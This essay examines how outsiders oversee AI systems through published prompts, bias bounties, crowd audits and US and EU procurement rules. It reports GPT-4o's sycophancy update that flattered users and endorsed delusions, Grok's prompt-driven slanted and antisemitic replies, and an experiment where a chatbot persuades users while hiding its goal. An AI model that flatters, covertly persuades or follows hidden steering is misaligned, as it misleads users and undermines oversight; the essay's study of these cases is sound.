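Twitter ran the best-known bounty for algorithmic harm in the summer of 2021, after users pointed out bias in how it cropped pictures. The company published the cropping model's code and invited people to show how it could cause harm. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, who generated artificial faces and altered them gradually to see which changes raised the model's score. The model tended to score faces higher when they looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another prizewinner found that the model cropped in favour of Latin script over Arabic.

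Twitter's contest worked because entrants could run the model as often as they liked. Kulynych found the bias by running the model, not by reading the code, which contained no instruction to prefer young faces. Twitter also had to write a scoring guide that defined what counted as a harm and how serious it was, because entrants and judges had no shared definition to rely on, as they might for a security flaw.

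Twitter had little to lose from the results because it had already decided to stop using the model for most pictures. The contest lasted about a week and did not become a permanent programme. In November 2022, after Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed most of the team that had organised the contest. The US Defense Department's 2024 bias bounty for chatbots was also temporary.

Three of the best-known bounties from AI companies, as announced, offered no reward for showing that the company itself had secretly steered its model. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safety rules on many different questions. Google's AI bounty of October 2025 covers attacks such as making an assistant leak a user's data, and directs complaints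 about content to the feedback buttons in its products.

A company has little reason to offer a bounty for finding steering that it deliberately wrote into its system prompt. An ordinary bug bounty buys information that the company lacks and wants, because it didn't intend the flaw. A furniture shop that told its assistant not to mention cheaper rivals would gain nothing by paying a customer to discover this. A company might pay for reports of unintended bias, or of unauthorised edits like the one xAI blamed for Grok's "white genocide" replies. Somebody else, such as a regulator, a consumer group or a newspaper, would have to fund bounties for deliberate steering.

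Such a payer would get false reports, as curl did. Almost any chatbot can produce one answer that looks biased, and screenshots are easy to make. The payer could instead require a repeatable test that specifies the questions, the number of attempts and a comparison case. It could also ask the claimant for a small deposit and return it if the report is honest. The reward would have to be large enough to cover the claimant's time and expenses for testing.

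### How prompts differ from code

Prompts are far easier to read than code. Someone with no programming knowledge could read even the long Claude prompt that leaked in May 2025 in little more than an hour, while a specialist could spend weeks on a large program and still miss a flaw like Heartbleed. If access to readable text were enough for public oversight, oversight should work better for prompts than for open-source software.

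The advantage shrinks once a reader finds something suspicious. Code determines what a program does, apart from its settings and the machine it runs on. Someone who suspected Heartbleed could run OpenSSL, send it a malformed request and see whether it returned memory that it shouldn't. A line in a prompt only makes some answers more likely, so a single test can't settle whether the line matters.

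People also agree more about security flaws than about flaws in prompts. Nobody thinks a web server should give its passwords to strangers. Even so, curl's maintainers spend much of their time on reports of real bugs that turn out not to be vulnerabilities. Disputes about prompts are harder to settle. Almost everyone could see what was wrong with Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, but some users would welcome the later instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased. The furniture shop might defend its silence about other shops as ordinary salesmanship, since a human assistant there would probably do the same.

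The greatest difference between open-source code and published prompts may be in who can fix a flaw. An outsider who finds one in open-source code can often write a fix, test it and send it to the maintainers. If they reject it, the licence allows the outsider to publish a corrected version, which other people can switch to. AI-written reports to curl have rarely included fixes, which is one reason they burden its maintainers. Someone who objects to a line in ChatGPT's or Grok's prompt can suggest different wording, but only the company can test it in the product or adopt it.

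### X's published recommendation code

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published on GitHub much of the code that chooses which posts its users see. This is the closest parallel to prompt publication, because the company released the code to earn public trust while keeping sole control of the live system.

Within hours, readers found that part of Twitter's code labelled posts by whether the author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes affected different groups, and Musk said he hadn't known about them. The company removed the labels from the public code the same day. Outsiders could confirm the deletion but couldn't check whether the live system had changed or whether the engineers' explanation was true.

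The label for Musk looked suspicious partly because Platformer had reported in February 2023 that engineers multiplied the reach of his posts by 1,000 after one attracted fewer views than he wanted. Users had noticed their feeds filling with his posts, and people inside the company explained why. When the code became public six weeks later, readers could not use it to determine what the system had done in February.

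They did learn how the company ranked posts. For each post, a model predicted the probability that a user would like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is that action's weight. In the figures Twitter published in April 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply that the post's author then responded to had a weight of 75, and a report had a weight of −369. A 10% chance of a like added 0.05 to a post's score, while a 1% chance of such a reply added 0.75. Anyone could see that the company valued conversation far more than approval, and could argue about whether this rewarded posts that provoke people.

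The predicted probabilities were harder to inspect because they came from a neural network whose roughly 48 million learned numbers Twitter did not publish. If the network had learned to predict more replies to one party's posts, those posts would have ranked higher without any change to the published formula.

The public code also went out of date. The company changed it little over the next two years, even as Musk continued to announce adjustments to the live feed, and did not post a large update until September 2025. Anyone who studied the code in the summer of 2025 was mostly reading about the system as it was in 2023. xAI's collection of Grok prompts has followed a similar pattern, with frequent updates at first and then a long period without any.

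In January 2026 the company published the code for a new system built around a model based on Grok. According to its description, the engineers had removed every hand-designed feature and most of the hand-written rules, so the model infers what each user wants from that user's past activity. The code as first released also omitted the weights in the scoring formula, which Twitter had disclosed in 2023. Readers could see which actions the model predicts, but they could no longer tell how much more a reply counts than a like.

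## What do crowds of users find that prompt readers miss?

Anyone with an X account can see which posts their feed shows them, even though the published code no longer specifies how much each kind of reaction counts. Users of many systems have found faults by comparing what they see. This method, called a crowd audit, requires no access to code or prompts.

In 2021, Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and colleagues called the spontaneous kind everyday algorithm auditing. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) summarises its four stages. One user notices something odd, that user tells others, they suggest explanations and test them, and the company changes the system or an authority steps in. For example, a customer of the furniture shop might post that its assistant never mentions a cheaper rival, and other customers might try their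 own questions. Real cases often skip a stage or stop early.

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) point out in *End-User Audits* that experts can test only for problems that occur to them. Users come across problems that nobody thought to test for.

### How people search for harm

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues watched 23 people look for harmful bias in Google Images, then asked them to keep a two-week diary of examples from any online system. Participants earned $5 per report, up to a limit, and sent in 160 reports. They found 86 of the examples by searching deliberately and came across the other 74 in ordinary use.

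Participants drew on their own lives to decide what to search for. One searched for "gamer" after conversations with a partner who played video games. The researchers had included weddings as a test because the results showed mostly Western, Christian ceremonies and few same-sex couples. Many participants also noticed that disabled people were missing.

When users rely on personal experience, a narrow group can miss problems. None of the study's volunteers described themselves as very conservative, so they might have been slow to notice if a chatbot treated conservative views unfairly.

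The reports also varied in quality, partly because the researchers had encouraged people to submit cases they were unsure about. Only 77 of the 160 reports described a problem as both algorithmic and harmful. Ten participants said they had trouble telling whether a bias existed, and people who viewed results for "beautiful woman" disagreed about whether the pictures showed a range of races.

### Twitter's cropped pictures

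On 18 September 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland tweeted a picture of himself and a Black colleague. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures for previews, and the preview kept showing Madland, who is white, even when he swapped their positions.

Other users devised a cleaner test by making a tall image with Barack Obama at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell at the other and enough blank space between them that the preview could fit only one face. The preview showed McConnell regardless of which man was on top. Some users suggested that a smile or glasses might explain the choice, and proposed lightening one face and darkening the other to find out. Li and colleagues counted 10,160 people who posted about the case over about two months, with a peak three days after Madland's post.

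Twitter's software cropped images using a model trained on records of where people look in pictures. The model scored each part of an image, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. Twitter had tested the model for bias before using it. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), Twitter described 200 trials for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people, and said its analyses had found no racial or gender bias.

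After the complaints, Twitter's researchers ran a much larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, joined randomly chosen celebrity photographs in pairs, 10,000 times for each comparison, and recorded which person the model favoured. A neutral model would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results:

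| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White and Black women | 57% |
| White and Black men | 52% |

The users had found a real bias, but their most famous example, the Obama and McConnell picture, made it look as if the model always chose the white person, when on average it did so 54% of the time. Twitter's first test was probably too small to detect a bias this small. At that rate, a test of 200 trials gives a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

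One user had run a more systematic test of 92 pairs on a plain white background, and the model favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues suggest that the model responds to contrast, though they call this explanation speculative. Most of their celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, while a white background would make dark skin stand out.

Users had also complained that previews sometimes showed a woman's body and cut off her head. Twitter checked 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, and found that the crop missed the head in only about three of each hundred, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. It concluded there was no evidence of this bias.

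Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, noticed that the pictures in the complaints mostly came from red-carpet events, where women stand in front of a wall of logos. They collected 336 such photographs and found the fault in 138 of them, or 41%. Twitter's model often picked out a logo at the height of the woman's body. Google's and Apple's cropping models kept the face in nearly all the same pictures. Twitter's average was accurate for its own sample, but it did not address the users' complaint, which was about conditions that the sample hardly included.

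Twitter began testing uncropped previews on phones in March 2021 and had extended them to everyone by May. It decided that people should choose how to crop their own pictures. The same episode led Twitter to run a bias bounty that summer.

### Projects that organise the crowd

Some crowd audits begin with an organiser. In September 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford opened ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors uploaded a photograph and saw how a model labelled the person in it. Some of the labels were racist or sexist. The model had learned its labels from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that researchers use to train image-recognition systems.

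Li and colleagues found 2,813 tweets about the project from 2,286 people. About half the tweets contained evidence, usually the label the writer had received. Paglen and Crawford closed the site after about two weeks, and the attention led to the removal of about 600,000 images from ImageNet. Paglen and Crawford already knew what they wanted to show, so the crowd mainly supplied examples and publicity.

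Lam and colleagues gave non-specialists more control by building a tool for auditing Perspective API, a widely used program that rates how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the tool's users found the problems that experts already knew about and others that nobody had reported.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

The best-documented problem that crowds of users have found in a chatbot is the flattery of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Leaked prompts led some observers to blame the wrong cause, but users had correctly noticed that the model had changed.

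According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it prominently. Over the following days, users found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT even supported delusions and destructive plans.

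By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The flattery came from how OpenAI scored the model's answers during training. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score, combined with other changes, had weakened the main score that kept flattery in check. OpenAI added the new score deliberately but did not intend the flattery that resulted.

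OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, so the company relied on the favourable numbers and released the update. Its Model Spec already had a rule against flattering people, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune.

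Users therefore helped to cause the problem as well as expose it. They rewarded flattery when they rated answers one at a time, but recognised a pattern that most of them disliked once they compared many answers in public. A company can collect a great deal of feedback and still miss what its users would notice if they talked to one another.

OpenAI says it was also monitoring internal signals, so complaints were probably not the only reason for the reversal. But public pressure was considerable. Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story, and thought it notable that OpenAI had addressed the problem on its news site.

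Even if ChatGPT's prompt had been public, readers could not have predicted the flattery, because no instruction had caused it. They would have seen Sunday night's correction to the prompt, but users had already started complaining by then. Users also noticed most of the Grok problems before anyone had traced them to a prompt.

### How many answers does it take to notice a change?

The flattery was easy to notice because it was so strong. Any one person could miss a smaller change, but a standard formula gives the number of answers needed to detect it.

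Suppose the furniture shop's assistant used to recommend the shop's own range in 50% of conversations about tables, and now does so in 60%. Let p₁ be the old rate and p₂ the new one. The number of answers needed from each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 means that a tester who compares two identical versions will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. The expression in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the change in the rate.

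For a shift from 50% to 60%, the bracketed sum is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the denominator is 0.01, so the tester needs about 385 answers from each version. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

| Change in how often an answer leans one way | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 5% to 60% | About 8 |
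| 50% to 60% | About 385 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,560 |
| 50% to 52% | About 9,800 |

(The formula is only a rough guide when the answer is as low as 8.)

Someone who asks the shop's assistant about tables once a day would need more than a year with each version to detect the shift from 50% to 60%, and almost 27 years with each to detect the shift to 52%. Small shifts can still matter. If a chatbot answers a million questions about an election, a move from 50% to 52% changes 20,000 answers.

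To get enough data, many users can pool their conversations, or an organised tester can send the same questions thousands of times. Either way, someone must have kept answers from before the change for comparison, because nobody knows how often a neutral chatbot should recommend a particular shop.

Pooling users' test results fails if people report only the surprising ones. Suppose 1,000 people each run a proper test on a chatbot that has not changed. About 50 will find a significant difference by chance, and they are the most likely to post about it. Someone would also have to collect the other 950 results to show that nothing had changed.

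### Personal answers and private conversations

Twitter's users could repeat one another's tests by uploading the same picture. Chatbot users often can't, because a chatbot may draw on a user's earlier conversations. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers even when the model and system prompt are the same. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made the flattery worse.

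In one of DeVos and colleagues' workshops, participants discussed a user's report that searching YouTube for beginners' lessons in game design led to recommendations aimed at men. Before judging the report, they wanted to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether personalised advertising was switched on. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer lacks the same kind of information.

A tester can avoid the problem by using a new account with no history. But this also removes any steering that depends on what the company knows about the user. If the furniture shop's assistant pushed expensive tables only on customers who had spent a lot before, a tester with a new account would never see it. To expose it, real customers would have to share their conversations and some of their purchase history.

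People readily post a chatbot's absurd praise for a silly idea, but few will publish a conversation about an illness or a debt, where bad advice could do them more harm. Public complaints are therefore likely to under-represent the subjects where people most need protection.

### Who gets heard

A few people with large audiences can decide whether a complaint succeeds. In the four cases that Li and colleagues studied, few participants posted more than once. Only 6% did in the Twitter cropping case, and at most 14% did in the others. The most frequent posters were mostly not the people whose posts spread furthest.

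The response to users' complaints can depend only loosely on the evidence they provide. Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old European paintings, tended to turn people of colour white. More than 70% of the tweets about it contained evidence, usually the user's own portrait, but no celebrity took up the complaint and few news articles covered it. The app's makers added an apology and a promise to fix the problem to its description, but the problem remained when Li and colleagues published their study, almost three years after the first complaints.

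The Apple Card case began in November 2019, when the well-known programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience. Less than 4% of the tweets about the case offered evidence, while 85% shared news and other information. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days.

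About a year and a half later, the regulator reported that it had found no illegal discrimination against women. Critics said its methods fell short of a modern algorithm audit, so the question is not fully settled. The case may have been a false alarm, yet it got a faster official response than Portrait AI's well-illustrated fault.

### A shared place to report flaws

The crowd audits of chatbots that got results in 2025 were mostly spontaneous and took place on social media. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a more orderly channel. They compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

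Even experienced researchers often did not know where to send a report, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Someone who found a problem in several chatbots had to fill in a separate form for each company, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI is a form that can send one report to many recipients, including developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. People first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could exploit it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs cases involving such material to the proper authorities. The later questions depend on these first answers. Only six fields are required, and people can download the finished report without sending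 it to anyone.

It is broad enough to cover hidden favouritism towards a company's own products, and it could also improve the evidence. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most existing forms collect only the model's name. Outsiders need the same details to compare answers from before and after an update.

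FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, so the incident databases that receive copies would have to count how many people have noticed the same problem. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the system leads more people to report problems or companies to fix them sooner.

### From a symptom to a cause

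A crowd can show that a chatbot's answers have changed, roughly when and on which subjects, but it usually can't show why. Users of Twitter's cropping tool debated whether skin colour, smiles or glasses explained its crops, and even Twitter's researchers, who had the model, found only a tentative explanation.

When users start complaining about a chatbot's answers, outsiders can check a dated public prompt to see whether an edit to it might be the cause. If the company changed a relevant line on the day the complaints began, testers can compare answers with and without that line. If the prompt did not change, they can look for the cause in training, retrieval filters or unpublished instructions.

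Readers can also tell the crowd what to look for. If the furniture shop publishes the line "do not name other shops", customers don't need 385 conversations to learn what the shop intended, and a handful of them can check whether the assistant follows it. This matters most for small businesses, which may have too few customers to form a crowd. Neither group would detect a slight preference that the shop had trained into its assistant. Finding that would take a specialist audit with access to the model.

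## What do users, companies and governments do with a published prompt?

Finding a problematic instruction helps people only if somebody responds. Users can trust the model's answers less or switch to another model, the company can change what its model does, and a government can penalise the company or stop buying from it.

### Showing users the instructions

The best evidence about users comes from an experiment that showed people a chatbot's instructions just before they talked to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) describe the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a bot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers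 instructed it to act as a canvasser, to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that this was its goal.

All participants talked to the same bot, and the server that ran it had no record of which group each participant was in. The three groups differed only in the disclosure they saw. The first group saw none. The second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying that the content was AI-generated. The third group's card also had a highlighted box that began "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The box then gave the policy the bot would argue for, the opening part of its actual prompt, and a note on how it would try to persuade the participant. This group's banner repeated the warning throughout the chat.

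| What participants saw | Participants | Average shift towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label, warning and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The label made no practical difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided beforehand to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points as negligible, and their estimate was close to zero (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.1). The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% to 99% said they had been. This raises doubts about Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI.

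Adding the warning and the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants who saw both argued with the bot more in their heads and rated it as more manipulative. They didn't become noticeably angrier or leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the bot and supported stronger penalties for it, but only by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

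Reading that the bot would try to change their minds gave people partial protection, but the bot still moved them by 6.3 points.

A prompt on a company's website would probably protect people much less. Participants in the experiment had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and the box explained the prompt in plain English before they reached it. Someone using Claude would have to find Anthropic's archive, pick out the relevant line among thousands of words and work out its effect. The experiment also tested the warning and the prompt together, so the warning might have accounted for the whole effect. Researchers could test both possibilities by adding one group that sees only the warning, one that sees only the prompt, and one that gets a link to the prompt.

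The bot's prompt was also unusually explicit, stating the aim in its first sentence. In the furniture shop's prompt, the instruction about rivals comes after a date and a length limit. Customers shown a card based on the experiment would see directly that the assistant is instructed to recommend the shop's own tables and not to name other shops.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, and they tested one model with one style of persuasion. People may also stop noticing such warnings once they see them every day. But the warnings may have more effect on real customers, who can leave at once, than on the participants, who had to chat for at least two rounds.

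Few companies would voluntarily show such a card, because it halves the persuasion they are paying for and makes people think worse of them. The card would have the same effects for a health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination. A company that wrote its own card could describe its purpose misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

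### Who reads a prompt on a website?

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people for *Who Controls the Conversation?* and found that 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts. Another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when a chatbot gives legal or medical advice. About 73% accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, but most still wanted disclosure.

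They were less keen on reading the whole text. The complete prompt was the most popular format, but it received only 27% of choices, compared with 23% for a summary. Summaries were the most popular format for the start of a new chat. The most popular times to receive the information were on first use (60%), after an update (55%) and on request in the settings (55%). An archive on a separate website doesn't reach users on first use or after an update unless the product points them to it.

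The survey probably overstates the general public's interest. Of the respondents, 44% used AI at least daily, and 88% already knew or suspected that system prompts exist. The researchers also explained the idea and showed examples before asking about it.

There seem to be no public figures for how many people read Anthropic's or xAI's prompts. GitHub shows visitor numbers only to people who help run a project, but stars are a rough sign of interest. The collection of leaked prompts grew from 7,500 stars in July 2025, when Neumann and colleagues gathered their data, to 70,500 in 2026. Even if each of those 70,500 stars represented a reader, there would be about one reader for every 7,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025.

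Software licences give a better idea of what to expect. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it.

A small readership matters less for prompts than for licences. A seller can ignore the sale it loses when one shopper rejects its licence. But a single reader who finds a bad line in Grok's prompt can publicise it, and that line affects everyone who uses the product. Whether this protects users depends on whether the company responds to the publicity.

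### What makes a company respond

Publicity affects a company through the people it depends on. The press works fastest, especially when the fault is simple enough to explain in a headline. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after its historical images spread, and xAI deleted the line about Musk and Trump from Grok's prompt after users posted it.

AI companies have a commercial reason to read their rivals' prompts and publicise what they find. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked the arrival of adverts in chatbots, as OpenAI was preparing to put them in ChatGPT. But a company will probably keep quiet about a rival's instructions if it steers its own model in the same way.

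Large corporate customers have more influence than individual subscribers. A bank that builds its assistant on another company's model signs a large contract and can demand changes before renewing it. One subscriber who leaves ChatGPT makes no difference to OpenAI, and loses a familiar tool and perhaps years of saved conversations.

Staff can refuse to write an instruction, leak it or resign. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Far fewer employees may know about one sentence in a prompt than knew about Maven, which was a large and visible project.

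Companies find it easiest to give in to criticism of an instruction when they can disown it. xAI blamed a recent hire for the line about Musk and Trump, and an unauthorised edit for the "white genocide" replies, so it could remove the text without anyone senior having to back down.

A company is much less likely to reverse an instruction that steers its chatbot's answers when its owner has publicly asked for that steering. Musk complained on X that Grok repeated the legacy media and promised to fix it, so critics who found the matching lines in the prompt were not exposing a secret. After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI removed the instruction permitting "politically incorrect" claims, then restored similar wording within days. Some users share Musk's views and may choose Grok because of them, in which case critical press coverage helps promote it. Shareholders cannot easily overrule an owner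 who controls the company, and employees who object may quit, leaving behind those who agree.

A very large customer might still have some influence, but the US government has not used it against xAI. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that a coalition of civil society groups told the White House that Grok broke the government's own rules on neutral AI, citing the "white genocide" replies among other evidence. By March 2026 the government had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform that serves more than three million people. xAI had agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, so it would have lost prestige and access but almost no revenue if the government had ended the contract.

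### What US agencies can ask vendors for

The neutrality rules come from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

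Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the specification, evaluations or other relevant documents.

Under that exception, a vendor whose prompt tells the model to treat one party's claims with more suspicion breaks the rule if it hides the line, but can argue that it complies if users can readily see it. The answers are just as slanted either way. The order does not specify whether a file on GitHub counts as readily accessible. A vendor can also choose to disclose an evaluation and keep the prompt secret.

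The order gives the Gemini images as an example of the problem and blames the model's training. Outside accounts pointed to terms that Google's software added to users' requests. If those accounts are right, the order misidentifies how Google steered the model.

In December 2025 the White House budget office explained how agencies should apply the order, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

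- its policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which is a document summarising training, risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

System prompts are on a second, optional list, for agencies that decide they need more information. The list covers the developer's own instructions and any that a reseller adds. It also includes the results of the vendor's tests for political bias.

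In its memo, OMB says only that agencies "should similarly consider" asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features to a model already under contract. A vendor doesn't have to report an edited prompt unless the agency has written that requirement into the contract, and nobody has to publish what the agency receives. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The penalties are stronger. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and its contracts must make the vendor pay for removing the model. But someone in the agency first has to recognise the violation. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues point out that the memo does not require anyone to test what a system prompt does, which implies that reading it is enough.

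Hickok objects that vendors evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them, and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. The objection about who receives complaints is slightly overstated, because the memo also requires agencies to set up their own process for staff to report biased answers. Members of the public who use a government chatbot have no similar way to report them.

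### What European officials receive

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, has developers send the prompt to a regulator. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which could pose large-scale risks. xAI signed only this chapter.

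Under Measure 7.1, signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, including its specification and system prompt. The teams that test the model also receive this material. The public may get only a summary, which Measure 10.2 requires where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

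The code refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that signatories must supply the prompts for all their own products that use the model, including the website, phone apps and API. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan view when users forced the model to answer subjective political questions in a set format, but its API prompt did not. An official who saw only the chat prompt might assume that both versions had this safeguard.

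Chan also suggests that officials compare the prompts they receive with copies outsiders have extracted. The leaked collections could therefore help a regulator even though nobody can fully authenticate them. But this is Chan's reading of the code, and the AI Office may read it more narrowly.

Even on Chan's reading, the code has gaps. It probably doesn't cover prompts written by businesses that build on a signatory's model, so the furniture shop's instructions would stay private. It also defines a system prompt as text that the model gets before the interaction begins, which seems to leave out the reminders that Anthropic can insert partway through a conversation.

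Signatories must update a report when they have reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If a deliberate change to the model causes this, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each updated report must have a version number and a list of changes. An edit to the prompt that leaves the safety case intact doesn't trigger an update, so a company could add a line favouring its own products and remove it before the next report.

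The code requires much more testing than the US memo does, but the tests concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the model and large-scale manipulation. Because manipulation is included, an official might object to a prompt that secretly pushed voters towards one party. The official would have little basis in the code for demanding a change if a chatbot promoted its maker's cloud service.

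The code's rules on serious incidents may help officials find the cause of a model's behavior more than the prompt on file does. If a model contributes to serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights, the signatory must send an initial report within 15 days. It must later explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful answers. After an episode like Grok's antisemitic posts, officials could use this rule to ask for the text the model had received, including any sentence missing from GitHub. They would first have to establish that the episode qualified as a serious incident.

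According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. It can also impose fines under the AI Act. US agencies have only the ordinary powers of a customer.

Other governments treat prompts as records to keep. Neumann and colleagues report that Australia's digital agency is trialling language models to assess suppliers' bids and tracks every change to its prompts so that it can show how it reached each result. Under the UK's ethics framework, public bodies should document their system prompts. Draft guidance in Singapore goes further and proposes testing how a system prompt affects a model's behaviour, such as whether the model discloses private data.

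### Bills before Congress and the states

The main US bill on publishing prompts, Senator Lummis's RISE Act, would give developers immunity from some lawsuits in return for disclosure. Lummis's office (2025) said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that doctors, lawyers and other professionals could then make informed choices about AI tools. Developers would also have to publish any constitution they used in training and the instructions they gave to the people who rated the model's answers. These documents could expose some steering that never appears in a prompt.

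In exchange, a patient harmed by an AI error could lose the right to sue the developer. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a strong reason to prevent errors, so the exchange protects patients only if doctors use the documents to choose better tools. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, and its intended effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed.

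| | US order and memo | EU code | RISE Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompt | The agency buying the model, if it asks | The AI Office and the model's evaluators | The public, apart from redacted trade secrets |
| Must the company report updates? | Only if the contract requires it | When the safety case no longer holds, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Within 30 days of a new version, to keep its immunity |
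| Must anyone test behaviour? | No; agencies may ask for the vendor's bias tests | Yes, for large-scale risks | The developer must publish its test methods and results, but need not test the prompt separately |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force for signatories | In committee |

Other proposals in Congress concern disclosure more generally. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs lead a House bill on transparency for the largest models. Bloomberg Government reported that they had consulted the companies at length to minimise objections, and that the industry prefers a softer approach. In *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, Gold (2026) reported a Senate measure that September under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. The commission already polices deceptive business practices, so it would be a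 natural choice to pursue a company that published a false prompt.

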